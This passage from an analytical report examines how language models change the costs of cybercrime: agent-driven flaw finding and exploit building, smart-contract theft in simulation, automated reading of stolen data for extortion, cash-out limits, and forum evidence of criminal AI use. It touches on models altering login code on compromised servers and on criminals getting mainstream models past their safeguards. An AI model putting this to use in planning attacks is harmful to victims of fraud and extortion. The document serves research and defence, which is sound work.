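| All 54 | $990 | $0.99 | $9.90 |

Carlini and colleagues concluded that such an attack was very unlikely to be profitable in 2025, even at these low costs. They compared the cost with the average bounty for a common type of web flaw on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports. That bounty was $501, well above $90, but the companies that paid it have millions of users. If a flaw's value is proportional to the number of users, one worth $501 at a company with a million users is worth 50 cents in an extension with 1,000. Bounties are only a rough guide to criminal income, since they reflect what companies choose to offer.

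If the price of a given level of ability has kept falling by 71% a year, the same search would now cost about $42, or $14 per severe flaw. Finding flaws would then be a minor expense, but a program with few users would still give an attacker few people to earn money from. Having a cheap model read 1,000 mailboxes would cost between $700 and $3,500, and about one of the 1,000 victims would pay if they paid at the rate seen in the Vastaamo case. Many flaws in extensions also affect only what happens in the browser and would not give an attacker the files on the computer.

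An attacker could make up for this by attacking many small programs. Reaching a million people through extensions with 1,000 users each would take 1,000 severe flaws. At the rate in the study, finding that many would mean searching about 67,000 extensions, which would cost $90,000 at 2025 prices or about $14,000 now. Even the higher figure is below the reported price of Cl0p's exploit. But the attacker would also have to build and run 1,000 separate attacks, so the plan only works if a model can do most of that work too.

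Neglected software does offer attackers one advantage, since its flaws may go unfixed for a long time. Carlini and colleagues emailed the developers about each flaw they confirmed. One developer replied and fixed the problem, and the others never answered.

### Getting more from a small break-in

Attackers also miss chances to make money from systems they have already broken into. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker who gets into a web server often just copies its database, which usually holds passwords only in scrambled form. A competent programmer could get more by changing the website's code. But websites use many programming languages and handle logins in many different ways, so the programmer would have to start again on each one, and few small websites are worth that much work.

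The researchers set up five common types of web server, written in four programming languages, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same instructions for each. It altered the login code as instructed on all five at the first attempt, and restarted four correctly. The restart failed on the fifth because of how the researchers had installed that server.

Five test servers with standard settings are a small sample, and nobody was defending them. The researchers also don't give a cost. But the result supports the idea that a model can do work that used to require a programmer for each victim. So does a separate test in which a model navigated an online-banking site.

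This could matter most for the surplus of access that criminals already have but struggle to use. A broker who can't sell access to a small company's server has already paid for the break-in, so earning even a few dollars from it would be a gain. Someone who buys access at the average price of $439 needs a much more lucrative victim to make a profit.

### Programs that hold money

A flaw's value is usually hard to estimate because it depends on who the victims are and what they would pay. Smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency and move it automatically according to fixed rules, are an exception. Anyone can see how much money a contract holds, and many developers publish the code. A thief who finds a suitable flaw can take the money without having to persuade a victim to pay.

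In December 2025, Anthropic published a study by Xiao, Killian, Carlini and colleagues that measured the cost and income of such attacks. The researchers collected 23,500 recently created, actively traded contracts with public code, and kept only the 2,849 (about 12%) that had at least $1,000 available for trading. They then ran agents on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so no real money was at risk.

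An agent using GPT-5 examined all 2,849 contracts at a cost of $3,476, or $1.22 each. It found two previously unknown flaws and extracted $3,694 in the simulation. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109.

The whole search made a profit of only $218. The more valuable flaw brought in about $2,500, and without it the search would have lost about $2,300. If flaws turn up at random at this rate, about two searches in five would find fewer than two flaws and would probably lose money. Timing also matters, because the more valuable flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available for trading.

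The $218 also leaves out every expense except the model. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, include other costs in a formula for the expected profit from examining one contract:

profit = share of contracts with a flaw × chance of finishing in time × success rate × income − cost of the examination

Gervais and Zhou's cost includes $3 per contract for infrastructure. Adding that to the Anthropic search would turn its $218 profit into a loss of about $8,300, and each flaw would have to bring in about $6,000 for the search to break even. Gervais and Zhou calculate the same break-even figure for attackers when one contract in 1,000 has a flaw of the kind they studied.

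Defenders in the model need flaws worth $60,000, ten times as much as attackers do. A gap of that size would arise if defenders earned bounties of about a tenth of the money at risk, while thieves could take all of it. Some flaws would therefore be profitable for a thief to find but not for an honest researcher.

The formula includes the chance of finishing in time because somebody else may reach the flaw first. Half of the past flaws that Gervais and Zhou could date had stayed open for more than 24 days before the real attack. But four days after the Anthropic agent found the less valuable of its two flaws, a real attacker independently used that flaw to steal about $1,000. If cheap models let many criminals search the same contracts, each can expect a smaller share of what they find.

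Gervais and Zhou ran six models on 36 smart contracts that thieves had attacked between 2021 and 2025. The 432 attempts cost $335, with the average per attempt ranging from $0.01 to $3.59 depending on the model. Together the models reproduced 26 of the attacks, worth $9.33 million, but a single contract accounted for 92% of that sum.

Xiao and colleagues found the same concentration when they tested models on attacks that took place after the models' training data ended. The models extracted up to $4.6 million, and two flaws accounted for 92% of the total. The income depended mainly on how much money a contract held and had no clear relation to the attack's complexity. This is a reason to doubt that attackers will spend much effort on the smallest targets for their own sake. Cheap searches are more useful for checking many contracts in the hope of finding a rare one that holds a lot of money.

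Agents have since improved. *EvoPoC* (2026) reports that every model it tested succeeded in more than 78% of known cases and extracted at least $86 million in simulation. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 extracted $44.7 million at $0.37 per case, while Claude Opus 4.7 extracted $45.5 million at $4.45 per case. These tests used contracts with known flaws, so they leave out the cost of examining thousands of contracts that yield nothing, which made the Anthropic search expensive.

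### From a flaw to a working attack

Smart contracts are short and easy to test. For ordinary software, Carlini and colleagues found in 2025 that models could describe a flaw but not turn it into a working attack. This changed within months. In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, which describes an experiment with QuickJS, a small program that runs the web language JavaScript. One of his agents had found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS. He then asked agents to build exploits for it under six sets of conditions, with various modern protections switched on.

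The agents built more than 40 different working exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six sets of conditions and Claude Opus 4.5 under four. Most of the tasks took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other runs Heelan had going at the same time. For a program with 1,000 users, even $150 is 15 cents per user.

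Heelan cautions that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the equivalent parts of Chrome or Firefox, and is far less complex. The agents also relied on known gaps in the protections and did not discover new ones. These are good reasons not to assume the agents could break into a major browser, but they matter less for little-used software, much of which is also small and simple.

Heelan expects the number of tokens an attacker can afford to become a tighter limit than the number of hackers. This requires an agent that can try many solutions without human help and check automatically whether one works. Writing exploits meets both conditions, because the attacker can do all of it on a private copy of the program. Heelan thinks his results are weaker evidence about moving around inside a victim's network, where one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the attack.

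The blog post *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* goes further and argues that exploits are becoming a cheap commodity. It says that models in 2025 mostly produced unfounded reports, but that agents can now test and improve their own work. An attacker who runs such an agent would waste much less effort on false positives.

Attackers who rely on public exploit code may waste more time than before. By mid-August 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups, 87% as many as in all of 2025. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake exploits written by AI now commonly appear when a flaw gets a lot of attention. The most common reason for rejecting a submission was that it contained no exploit code.

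### Twice as many recorded flaws

If models made flaws much cheaper to find, the number of known flaws should rise, and it has. Authorised organisations can number reported flaws and add them to a public catalogue. The catalogue gained more than 100,000 entries between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to VulnCheck's count in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck believes researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help.

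*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the share of catalogued flaws that attackers are known to have used has stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total has doubled, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. On another count that Cornelißen gives, new entries rose from 48,150 in 2025 to 97,664 in 2026 by 14 November. At 1.4%, the number exploited would rise from about 670 to about 1,370.

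Other measures show a smaller increase. Cisco's research unit Talos found that recorded flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%, implying that the exploited share fell by about a third (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*).

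These sources all agree that attackers are using more flaws than before. They disagree about whether exploitation has kept up with discovery, partly because they use different lists. Attackers also may not yet have used many of the flaws published this autumn. VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2026, the median gap between a flaw's publication and the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

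The steady 1.4% share is hard to interpret. The website Zero Day Clock tracks both numbers but deliberately reports them without dividing one by the other. More organisations can now issue catalogue numbers, so the catalogue would have grown even if nobody had found more flaws. That change does not explain the growth in the list of exploited flaws. The share could therefore have stayed steady because two unrelated trends happened to match.

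A better test is whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds as often as they use others. If models mostly found trivial flaws that no criminal wants, attackers should use a smaller share of them. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.2%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who concludes that frontier models are, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

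Very little of this evidence is about programs with few users. At least part of the surge comes from some of the world's most widely used software. According to Hinton, Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October, and attackers had already exploited one of the 1,415. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study flaws that a developer has already fixed, and then attack people who haven't installed the update. This works best against software with many users, because some of them will always install the update late.

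### Would anyone record a minor flaw?

A flaw enters the catalogue only if somebody reports it and an organisation gives it a number. Many of the findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's Claude Mythos model to look for flaws in other people's software, have not got that far. When VulnCheck analysed the first half of 2026, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to catalogue entries and attackers had used only one, according to Poireault. By 9 November, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 entries. Some of the findings may be duplicates or mistakes, and developers may still be working on others. *Bilan après 5 mois* (Baba Aissa, 2026) puts the number of flaws found after five months at 26,000, with less than 1% repaired.

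Criminals have no reason to report the flaws they find. An attack on a little-used program will therefore show up in the figures only if a victim or researcher notices it, works out which flaw the attacker used and reports it.

Official lists of exploited flaws can easily miss attacks on specialised software. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free program for managing patient records. In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 flaws in it. VulnCheck put vulnerable copies of the program online in seven countries as decoys, and the first attacks came within a day of the first large batch of flaws being published. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports 1,053 attacks in less than three weeks, from a small number of attackers using eight different flaws. None of the eight was on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

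OpenEMR is well known, and its patient records are the kind of data extortionists look for. The attackers also had published flaws to work from, so the case doesn't show that criminals are searching little-used programs for new flaws. But VulnCheck saw the attacks only because it had set up decoys. Nobody is likely to set up decoys for a browser extension with 800 users, so criminals could start attacking many such programs without any of these counts changing.

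## Which of the attacker's costs fall, and which stay?

Besides finding flaws and reading files, a criminal has to write to victims, bargain with them, keep servers running, turn the proceeds into spendable money and stay out of prison. Language models make some of this work much cheaper and hardly affect the rest.

| Cost | Do models lower it? | Evidence | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
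| Finding flaws | Yes, a lot | Recorded flaws doubled in 2026, and VulnCheck believes AI helped find most of them | A program with few users brings in little money |
| Gaining access | Somewhat | Heelan's agents built working exploits for tens of dollars | Access was already cheap, at an average of $439 |
| Writing to victims | Yes, a lot | Heiding and colleagues cut the work per email from 30 minutes to one | A click or a reply is not a payment |
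| Reading data | Yes, a lot | A cheap model reads a mailbox for $0.70 to $3.50, a person for about $67 | Many files contain nothing anyone would pay to hide |
| Negotiating | Probably | Some groups send victims legal analyses written with AI, but nobody has measured the effect on payments | Victims doubt the promise, whoever words it |
| Hosting | Partly | Hughes and colleagues find that AI has disrupted logistics more than hacking | Hosting companies and police close servers |
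| Cash-out | Hardly | A model filled in a bank transfer for $3 in a test by Carlini and colleagues | Banks ask for confirmation, and few people will move stolen money |
| Keeping a reputation | No sign of it | None | Victims can't check that a criminal has deleted their data |
| Avoiding arrest | No sign of it | None | Every extra victim may go to the police |

### What a saving on one stage is worth

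Suppose reading files makes up 10% of the cost of an attack. Even if reading became free, the attack would cost only 10% less. More generally, if a stage makes up a share s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper, then:

saving = s × (1 − 1/k)

If reading makes up 10% of an attacker's total costs, halving the cost of reading saves 5% of the total, and cutting it to a hundredth saves 9.9%. Any further cuts could save at most another 0.1% of the original total.

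Karakurt's negotiator, Deniss Zolotarjovs, took 10% of the ransom. If a model had done his whole job for free, including reading the files, his partners would have kept all of it instead of 90%, or 11% more. That would hardly have changed which companies were worth attacking.

A small saving matters more when the attack barely makes a profit. If an attack costs $50,000 and brings in $52,000, cutting the cost by 10% raises the profit from $2,000 to $7,000. If the attack brings in $400,000, the same cut raises the profit from $350,000 to $355,000, an increase of only 1.4%.

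A lack of time can limit a group as much as a lack of money. If a group can read the files of 10 victims a week and negotiate with 15, it can handle only 10. A model might let it read the files of 1,000 a week, but it could still negotiate with only 15, so it would handle 50% more victims, not 100 times as many.

This arithmetic is based on what criminals spend today, so it misses work that is too expensive for them to attempt. Suppose a thief with 1,000 stolen mailboxes thinks that reading them would bring in an extra $30,000. Paying people to read them would cost $67,000, so he leaves them unread. Reading is then 0% of his costs, and by the formula, cheaper reading would save him nothing. But at $2 per mailbox, a model could read them all for $2,000, and the thief would make a profit as long as contacting victims, bargaining and collecting payment cost less than $28 per mailbox.

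Today's costs are therefore a reasonable guide to extortion of large companies, where people already read the files, but not to attacks on individuals and small firms, whose files have rarely been worth a person's time. That doesn't make those attacks profitable, though. At the payment rate in the Vastaamo case, demanding €500 from each of the 1,000 mailbox owners would bring in about $510, not $30,000.

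### Writing to victims

The phishing experiment that Heiding and colleagues first reported in 2024 shows how far the cost of contacting a target had already fallen. Their automated emails cost about nine cents each, including a minute of human work. An email that took an expert 30 minutes would cost about $1.20 at the same wage, or 13 times as much. About four of the nine cents pay for the minute of human work, so even a free model would save at most another 56% unless the criminal also dropped the human check.

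More recent evidence suggests that criminals do use models to write opening emails. Hughes and colleagues list this, along with other forms of social fraud, among the few areas where AI has clearly changed cybercrime. Their evidence comes mainly from criminals' forums and chat channels, so it is better evidence of use than of profit.

A stolen mailbox could make messages to the victim's contacts more convincing, because it shows whom the victim trusts and how they write to each other. Carlini and colleagues expect models to exploit this but did not test it. They also point out that any recipient who becomes suspicious may warn the victim, and the attacker may then lose access to the computer. Sending more messages costs almost nothing in tokens but makes a warning more likely.

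### Getting money out of a bank

Stealing a bank password is much easier than stealing the money in the account. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, start from a US rule that limits consumers' losses from electronic fraud to $50. Most banks go further and refund everything. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, any customer could send her savings to herself, claim theft and collect a refund. Banks could not offer these refunds unless they could usually reverse or trace transfers.

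Their examples support this. In five thefts from businesses and a charity, criminals took about $5 million, but the banks blocked or recovered about $4 million. Taking small amounts is no easier. A thief who wants to steal $10,000 in transfers of $10 needs 1,000 of them to go unnoticed. He has an even chance of succeeding only if the risk of discovery is below 0.07% per transfer.

This is why thieves need money mules. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim loses nothing and the mule is left $8,100 in debt, so the thief has in effect stolen from the mule.

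Mules are much scarcer than passwords. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in the ten days researchers watched it, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Most mules handle only one transfer, so emptying all those accounts would take about 300,000 new mules every year. Cisco claimed in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each available mule.

Prices on criminal markets are consistent with this. Sellers asked for at most about 5% of the money in an account, leaving the rest for whoever could get it out. Florêncio and Herley warn that these were only asking prices, and that no published study had documented a completed sale.

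Criminals already have more stolen passwords than they can use, so a model that finds twice as many in stolen email only adds to the surplus. Models might help more with recruiting money mules, since recruiters rely on persuasive stories about working from home. But each mule needs a real bank account, which the bank soon freezes. Even if models helped recruiters find ten times as many mules, Cisco's ratio of 10,000 stolen logins per mule would only fall to 1,000.

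The study is old and covers only US consumers' bank accounts, but a more recent test ran into a similar obstacle. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to send $500 through the website of a large international bank. They assumed that the attacker could already control what happened on the page, and passed the model's commands to the browser by hand. The model worked through the menus and forms with 11 clicks and 7 text entries. It processed about a million tokens, mostly because it reread the code of each page, which cost $3.

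The real bank would have stopped the transfer, because it asks customers for a second confirmation before they pay a new recipient. The million tokens cost $3, or 0.6% of the $500 transfer, while a mule on a 10% commission would have taken $50. With the cheap models of late 2026, the same tokens would cost between 10 and 50 cents. That would save the thief less than $3, and he would still need to get past the second confirmation.

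Extortion avoids much of this problem, because the victims send the money themselves. They can complete the bank's checks, and no bank can reverse a payment in cryptocurrency. The criminal still has to launder the proceeds, but doesn't need a new mule for every victim. Cheap reading is therefore likely to be worth more to extortionists, who are short of victims willing to pay, than to thieves who empty bank accounts.

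### A thousand victims at once

In May 2023, the Cl0p group used a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from a very large number of organisations. TechRadar's *Clop ransomware gang admits MoveIT attack following Microsoft accusation* reports that the attack began on 27 May, during a US holiday weekend. Cl0p published a notice telling victims to contact the group within seven days, whereas extortionists normally contact their victims. ITPro's *MOVEit cyber attack* reports speculation in the security industry that the group had lost control of the attack. The CyberWire's *Cl0p may have been too successful with its most recent caper* also reports signs that the group was struggling to handle the data.

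Reports at the time suggested that Cl0p was still sorting through gigabytes of files before it began negotiating. A model could help with that sorting. In the earlier calculation about the TITAN group, reading all the text in 700 gigabytes of files cost $175 to $875, so reading the same amount from each of 1,000 companies would cost at most $875,000. People would need about 9.7 million hours to read it all, so no group could have done it by hand.

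The evidence that Cl0p was overwhelmed is indirect, though, because outsiders saw only the notice and the delay. Asking victims to get in touch could also have been a sensible way to save work, since it leaves the criminal talking mostly to people likely to pay, as the absurd story in a Nigerian scam email does.

Cl0p probably didn't have many victims waiting to negotiate either. Coveware's *Ransom monetization rates fall to record low* (2023) says the campaign might affect over 1,000 companies directly, but only a tiny percentage tried to negotiate, and fewer still considered paying. Cl0p had sharply raised its demands, and those who paid gave several times the global average of $740,144.

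Coveware estimated that Cl0p might earn $75 million to $100 million from a small handful of victims, according to SecurityWeek. If 30 companies had paid, or about 3% of the victims, the average payment would be $2.5 million to $3.3 million. The estimate may be too high, because Coveware's Bill Siegel told TechTarget that Cl0p's 2021 campaign was probably its most successful financially, and Coveware's figures suggest that campaign earned tens of millions of dollars.

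Refusals therefore probably cost Cl0p more than its backlog did. A model would have increased the group's income only if a detailed account of the stolen files had persuaded some of the companies that refused to pay. If just one more company in every hundred had paid the average ransom, Cl0p would have earned an extra $7.4 million, more than eight times the highest estimate of the cost of reading all the files. But Siegel pointed out that companies had a reason to refuse besides distrust of the criminals, since paying did not free them from their duty to report the theft.

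Cl0p also had to store and distribute what it stole. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the group used torrents, which let users share pieces of a file with one another. Models can help choose which files to publish, but the group still needs machines to host them.

### The dull work behind an attack

Much of the work in cybercrime resembles a tedious office job. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on posts from an archive of criminal forums and chat channels, and on eleven interviews with people who ran booters, services that knock websites or online gamers offline for a fee. When asked how they spent their time, most of these operators described maintenance.

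Someone has to rent, set up and maintain the dozens of servers that the largest booters run. Customers also need help with payments and instructions, and they leave quickly if the service fails. Few competent people are willing to manage the servers, and when one of these managers quits, the booter can soon lose its customers. One former operator said he "lost all motivation" after almost a year. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary by the researchers, says people leave this work more often because of burnout than because of court cases.

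Collier and colleagues give two reasons why criminals had not automated more of their work. Many lacked the skill, and hosting companies, payment firms and police kept shutting their services down. A language model could help with the lack of skill by writing scripts or answering customers' questions. It could also help a group reopen after a shutdown, but the group would still need a new host and might lose customers in the meantime.

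Using a language model would often save little in wages, since forum moderators typically worked for nothing or for about $20 a month. The larger benefit would be replacing workers who get bored and leave, so a service could last longer and handle more customers. Collier and colleagues argue that their findings also apply to the people who help ransomware victims pay, though they did not interview ransomware groups.

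More customers and victims also mean more people who might complain to the police. Booter operators often believed only their customers were legally responsible, but the researchers say they were generally wrong. If each victim adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of arrest, and the criminal would pay $1 million to avoid prison, the risk costs him $10 per victim, five times the $2 cost of reading a mailbox. A model that lets him threaten ten times as many people also makes his total risk about ten times as large.

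### How criminal ventures grow and stall

Criminals who want to turn cheap reading into a business face many of the same problems as the founders of a technology company. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, use this comparison to explain why some kinds of cybercrime grow and others don't. Their account has six parts, which apply to tailored extortion as follows:

1. Certain conditions have to exist before anyone can start. Cheap models, cryptocurrency and a surplus of stolen access now provide them.
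2. Newcomers face barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill. Models lower the skill needed to read files in any language.
3. The venture needs a way to grow beyond a few attacks. Automated reading could provide one.
4. Bottlenecks slow that growth. Here they include bargaining, collecting payment and keeping servers online.
5. Defenders have to be absent or ineffective. Companies with good advice increasingly refuse to pay for silence, which makes this condition harder to meet.
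6. Growth eventually reaches a limit, for example because too many criminals compete for the same victims.

Models clearly help with the second and third parts, but a venture can stall at any of the six.

Criminals also have to grow without investors. In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers write that a malware gang has to pay for new products out of its profits, with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A large fixed cost is therefore a greater obstacle to a gang than to an ordinary start-up. Models let a criminal try an idea for a few hundred dollars and drop it if it fails.

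But an extortionist who can read a mailbox for $2 has an advantage only until rivals do the same. Florêncio and Herley argue that password theft was a bad business partly because anyone could enter it and copy a successful idea. Newcomers kept arriving until the average thief earned no more than he could elsewhere, while banks and customers grew more careful.

Competition could hurt extortion even more, because several criminals can hold copies of the same secret. A victim who pays one group and then hears from another learns that paying doesn't keep the secret safe, and other victims may learn this too. Some of the gain from reading stolen data cheaply would then disappear as more criminals started doing it.

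Criminals may also see little reason to change a method that works. RUSI's commentary argues that they have more potential victims than they can attack and innovate mainly when their income falls, so few are likely to adopt AI agents widely unless existing methods become much less profitable. That may be starting to happen to data-only extortion. But groups that can still find victims willing to pay very large sums, as some law firms did, have less reason to change.

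## What do criminals say they use language models for?

Falling costs change cybercrime only if criminals respond to them, and one way to find out how they are responding is to read what they write to one another. Hughes and colleagues studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to July 2026. They published their results in March 2026 and later extended them. They found much curiosity and experimentation, but little sign that AI had changed how most cybercrime makes money.

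### Two possible futures

The researchers first described two extremes. They named one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after the anime series Ghost in the Shell. In this scenario, one person runs a whole criminal business using a package of agents that does the work of a gang. People would still do some of the work, because home-made tools are unreliable and police and technology companies keep changing their defences. Rival operators would compete for the same hijacked computers and servers.

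The other extreme is "Vibercrime", in which criminals mainly use models for help with programming. The name comes from vibe coding, which means telling a model in ordinary language what a program should do and paying little attention to the code it writes. Skilled criminals would work somewhat faster and might need fewer colleagues, while beginners would sell shoddy tools they didn't understand. The market would otherwise change little.

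A small gang could not supervise tailored blackmail conversations with thousands of people at once, so help with programming would not be enough. The gang would need something close to the Stand-Alone Complex.

### How the researchers read the forums

The posts came from CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The researchers searched it for words related to AI and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 chosen to cover a range of topics, and 2,603 that a language model running on their own machines picked out as relevant to vibe coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

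Using several samples was important. About a fifth of the threads that the model picked were irrelevant, and most of the others were long conversations about vibe coding, because the researchers had asked for those. From these threads alone, programming would have seemed to be the main use of AI, but the other two samples showed that other uses were far more common.

The researchers later extended the search to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. The extended search found 175,290 threads in total. If the archive's coverage stayed the same, new threads were appearing about four times as fast as before. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", so many of the threads probably had little to do with AI.

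### What forum users do with models

Forum users mostly use models in schemes they had already partly automated, which earn very little per attempt. They fill websites with machine-written articles to attract visitors and earn advertising money. They also sell machine-written e-books, run networks of fake social media accounts and promote dubious cryptocurrencies. These schemes often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week, and most still take a lot of manual work. E-book sellers copy the text out of the chatbot, edit it and try to make it sound human. Website owners who publish unedited text risk a low search ranking.

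Romance fraud, in which criminals feign affection or sexual interest for money, is another common use. Some fraudsters use models to chat with more victims at once. Others use generated pictures and cloned voices to make a small number of conversations more convincing, which is closer to a targeted attack than a mass one. One user who sold sexual content under a false identity described replying with voice messages in a cloned voice because this helped people trust the seller.

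In programming, models mostly helped people who could already program, by saving them time looking up error messages and examples. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask for. The ready-made scripts that forum members already shared and sold were more useful to them than models. The researchers found no credible account of a forum user using a model to find a new software flaw. Heelan's agents built dozens of working exploits in early 2026, but he is an experienced security researcher, and most forum users lack his skills.

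Models sold specifically for crime did badly. Sellers advertised them as free of safeguards and sometimes as specially trained for hacking. Most discussion of them was requests for free access, speculation, and complaints that they couldn't write working code without expert help. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". From early 2024, interest shifted to getting mainstream models to ignore their safeguards, but users complained that the methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. ReliaQuest, a security company, points out that a good criminal AI tool is expensive and difficult to build, which helps explain why so much of the underground trade is in access to existing models.

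Another study suggests that criminals who handle stolen money have shown even less interest. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 373,024 posts and comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities on the dark-web forum Dread. Only 1,102 (0.3%) mentioned AI, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The communities devoted to banks and money laundering mentioned it eight times in about 17,700 posts and comments, compared with the 52 or so mentions expected at the average rate for all nine communities.

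This fits the earlier evidence that models do little to reduce the cost of cashing out. But a keyword count misses people who use a model without mentioning it. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI is of little use for this work, adoption is slow, or people avoid discussing it in a semi-public place.

### Wide adoption, little extra income

From January 2026, large numbers of forum users adopted coding assistants, especially Anthropic's Claude, as was also happening in the legitimate software industry. They mostly used them to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, not attack code. Beginners still struggled to get anything useful, and complaints about hard-to-maintain code became more common.

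Many users announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others reported that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. In a typical discussion of personal finances, people mentioned supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work. Hughes and colleagues describe AI's help with coding as "a new baseline rather than a gold rush".

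Agents mostly did dull jobs such as administration, maintenance and running bots. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers had found no market on these forums for agents that would set up servers, manage hijacked computers or cash out. The 2026 sample included some discussion of agents, but nothing close to a ready-made system that could do the work of a criminal gang.

The effect of AI on honest work could matter more. Many forum users have day jobs in IT and fear losing them to AI, which could push them and others further into crime, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. If that happened, criminal groups could pay less to hire skilled programmers, who get the most out of the models.

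### Why returns fall when everyone automates

A scheme becomes saturated when so many people are running it that newcomers can no longer make a profit. Suppose advertisers pay a total of $100,000 a month to people who run spam websites, and running a set of sites costs $1,000 a month, including the owner's time. The number of people the scheme can support is:

number of people = total income / cost per person

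Suppose spam websites earn $100,000 a month in total and each costs $1,000 a month to run. That income can support 100 people with one website each. If a language model cuts the cost to $100, the first people to use it make a profit of $900 a month. Others copy them until 1,000 people share the same income and each earns $100, just enough to cover the cost. There are then ten times as many spam websites, but their total income is the same.

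Total income can also shrink. Forum users complained that Google's AI summaries and chatbots were keeping visitors away from their sites. If this halved the total income in the example, 500 of the 1,000 people would have to leave or lose money. Many spammers responded by using models to publish even more, which increases competition and lowers the income per site further.

Romance fraudsters described similar problems. They said some lonely people now talk to chatbots instead of strangers, and those who still talk to strangers are more suspicious of anything that looks automated. Some fraudsters have therefore gone back to targeting fewer people, giving each more personal attention and charging them more. Saturation of mass fraud could make tailored attacks more attractive.

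Extortion would probably saturate more slowly than spam, because a company's stolen files don't lose their value when criminals attack another company. But people who receive several threats may start to ignore them all, as many already ignore false claims that their webcam was hacked.

### Why criminals don't trust what other criminals sell

Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), asked why criminals would sell a stolen card number for between 50 cents and $12 when it might give access to several thousand dollars. One reason was that many sellers were cheats, known as rippers, who took the money and delivered nothing, or sold the same number to several buyers. Buyers couldn't check what they were getting, and they couldn't get a refund if they were cheated.

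In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe how buyers' uncertainty about quality can destroy a market. Suppose the values of criminal tools to their sellers are evenly spread between $0 and $100, and each tool is worth 50% more to buyers. If buyers could judge quality, every tool could be sold. If they can't, and the price is $60, sellers will offer only tools worth less than $60 to them. The average tool on offer is then worth $30 to its seller and $45 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $60. The same thing happens at any other price, so nobody trades.

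Cheating can also act like a tax on a market that survives. In one of Herley and Florêncio's examples, a card number costs $3.50, a working one brings in $35 through fraud, and buyers want to double their money. If q is the share of card numbers that come from cheats, then:

35 × (1 − q) = 7

This gives q = 0.8, so buyers pay for five numbers to get one that works, and each working number really costs them $17.50. The 80% is only an illustration, because it assumes banks block 90% of fraud and applies to chat-channel markets that are long out of date.

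Criminals can avoid this cost by dealing repeatedly with partners they know. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected the underground economy to have two tiers. Organised gangs would make most of the money and stay largely out of sight, while newcomers and cheats would fill the open markets. Activity in those markets is a poor guide to income. In the Klondike gold rush, for comparison, more than 100,000 people set out and fewer than 4,000 found gold.

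*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) found forum discussions of 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice. Experienced users dismissed some as scams or as ordinary chatbots with their safeguards removed. One warned that the seller of an AI phone-fraud tool could be secretly collecting whatever its buyers stole.

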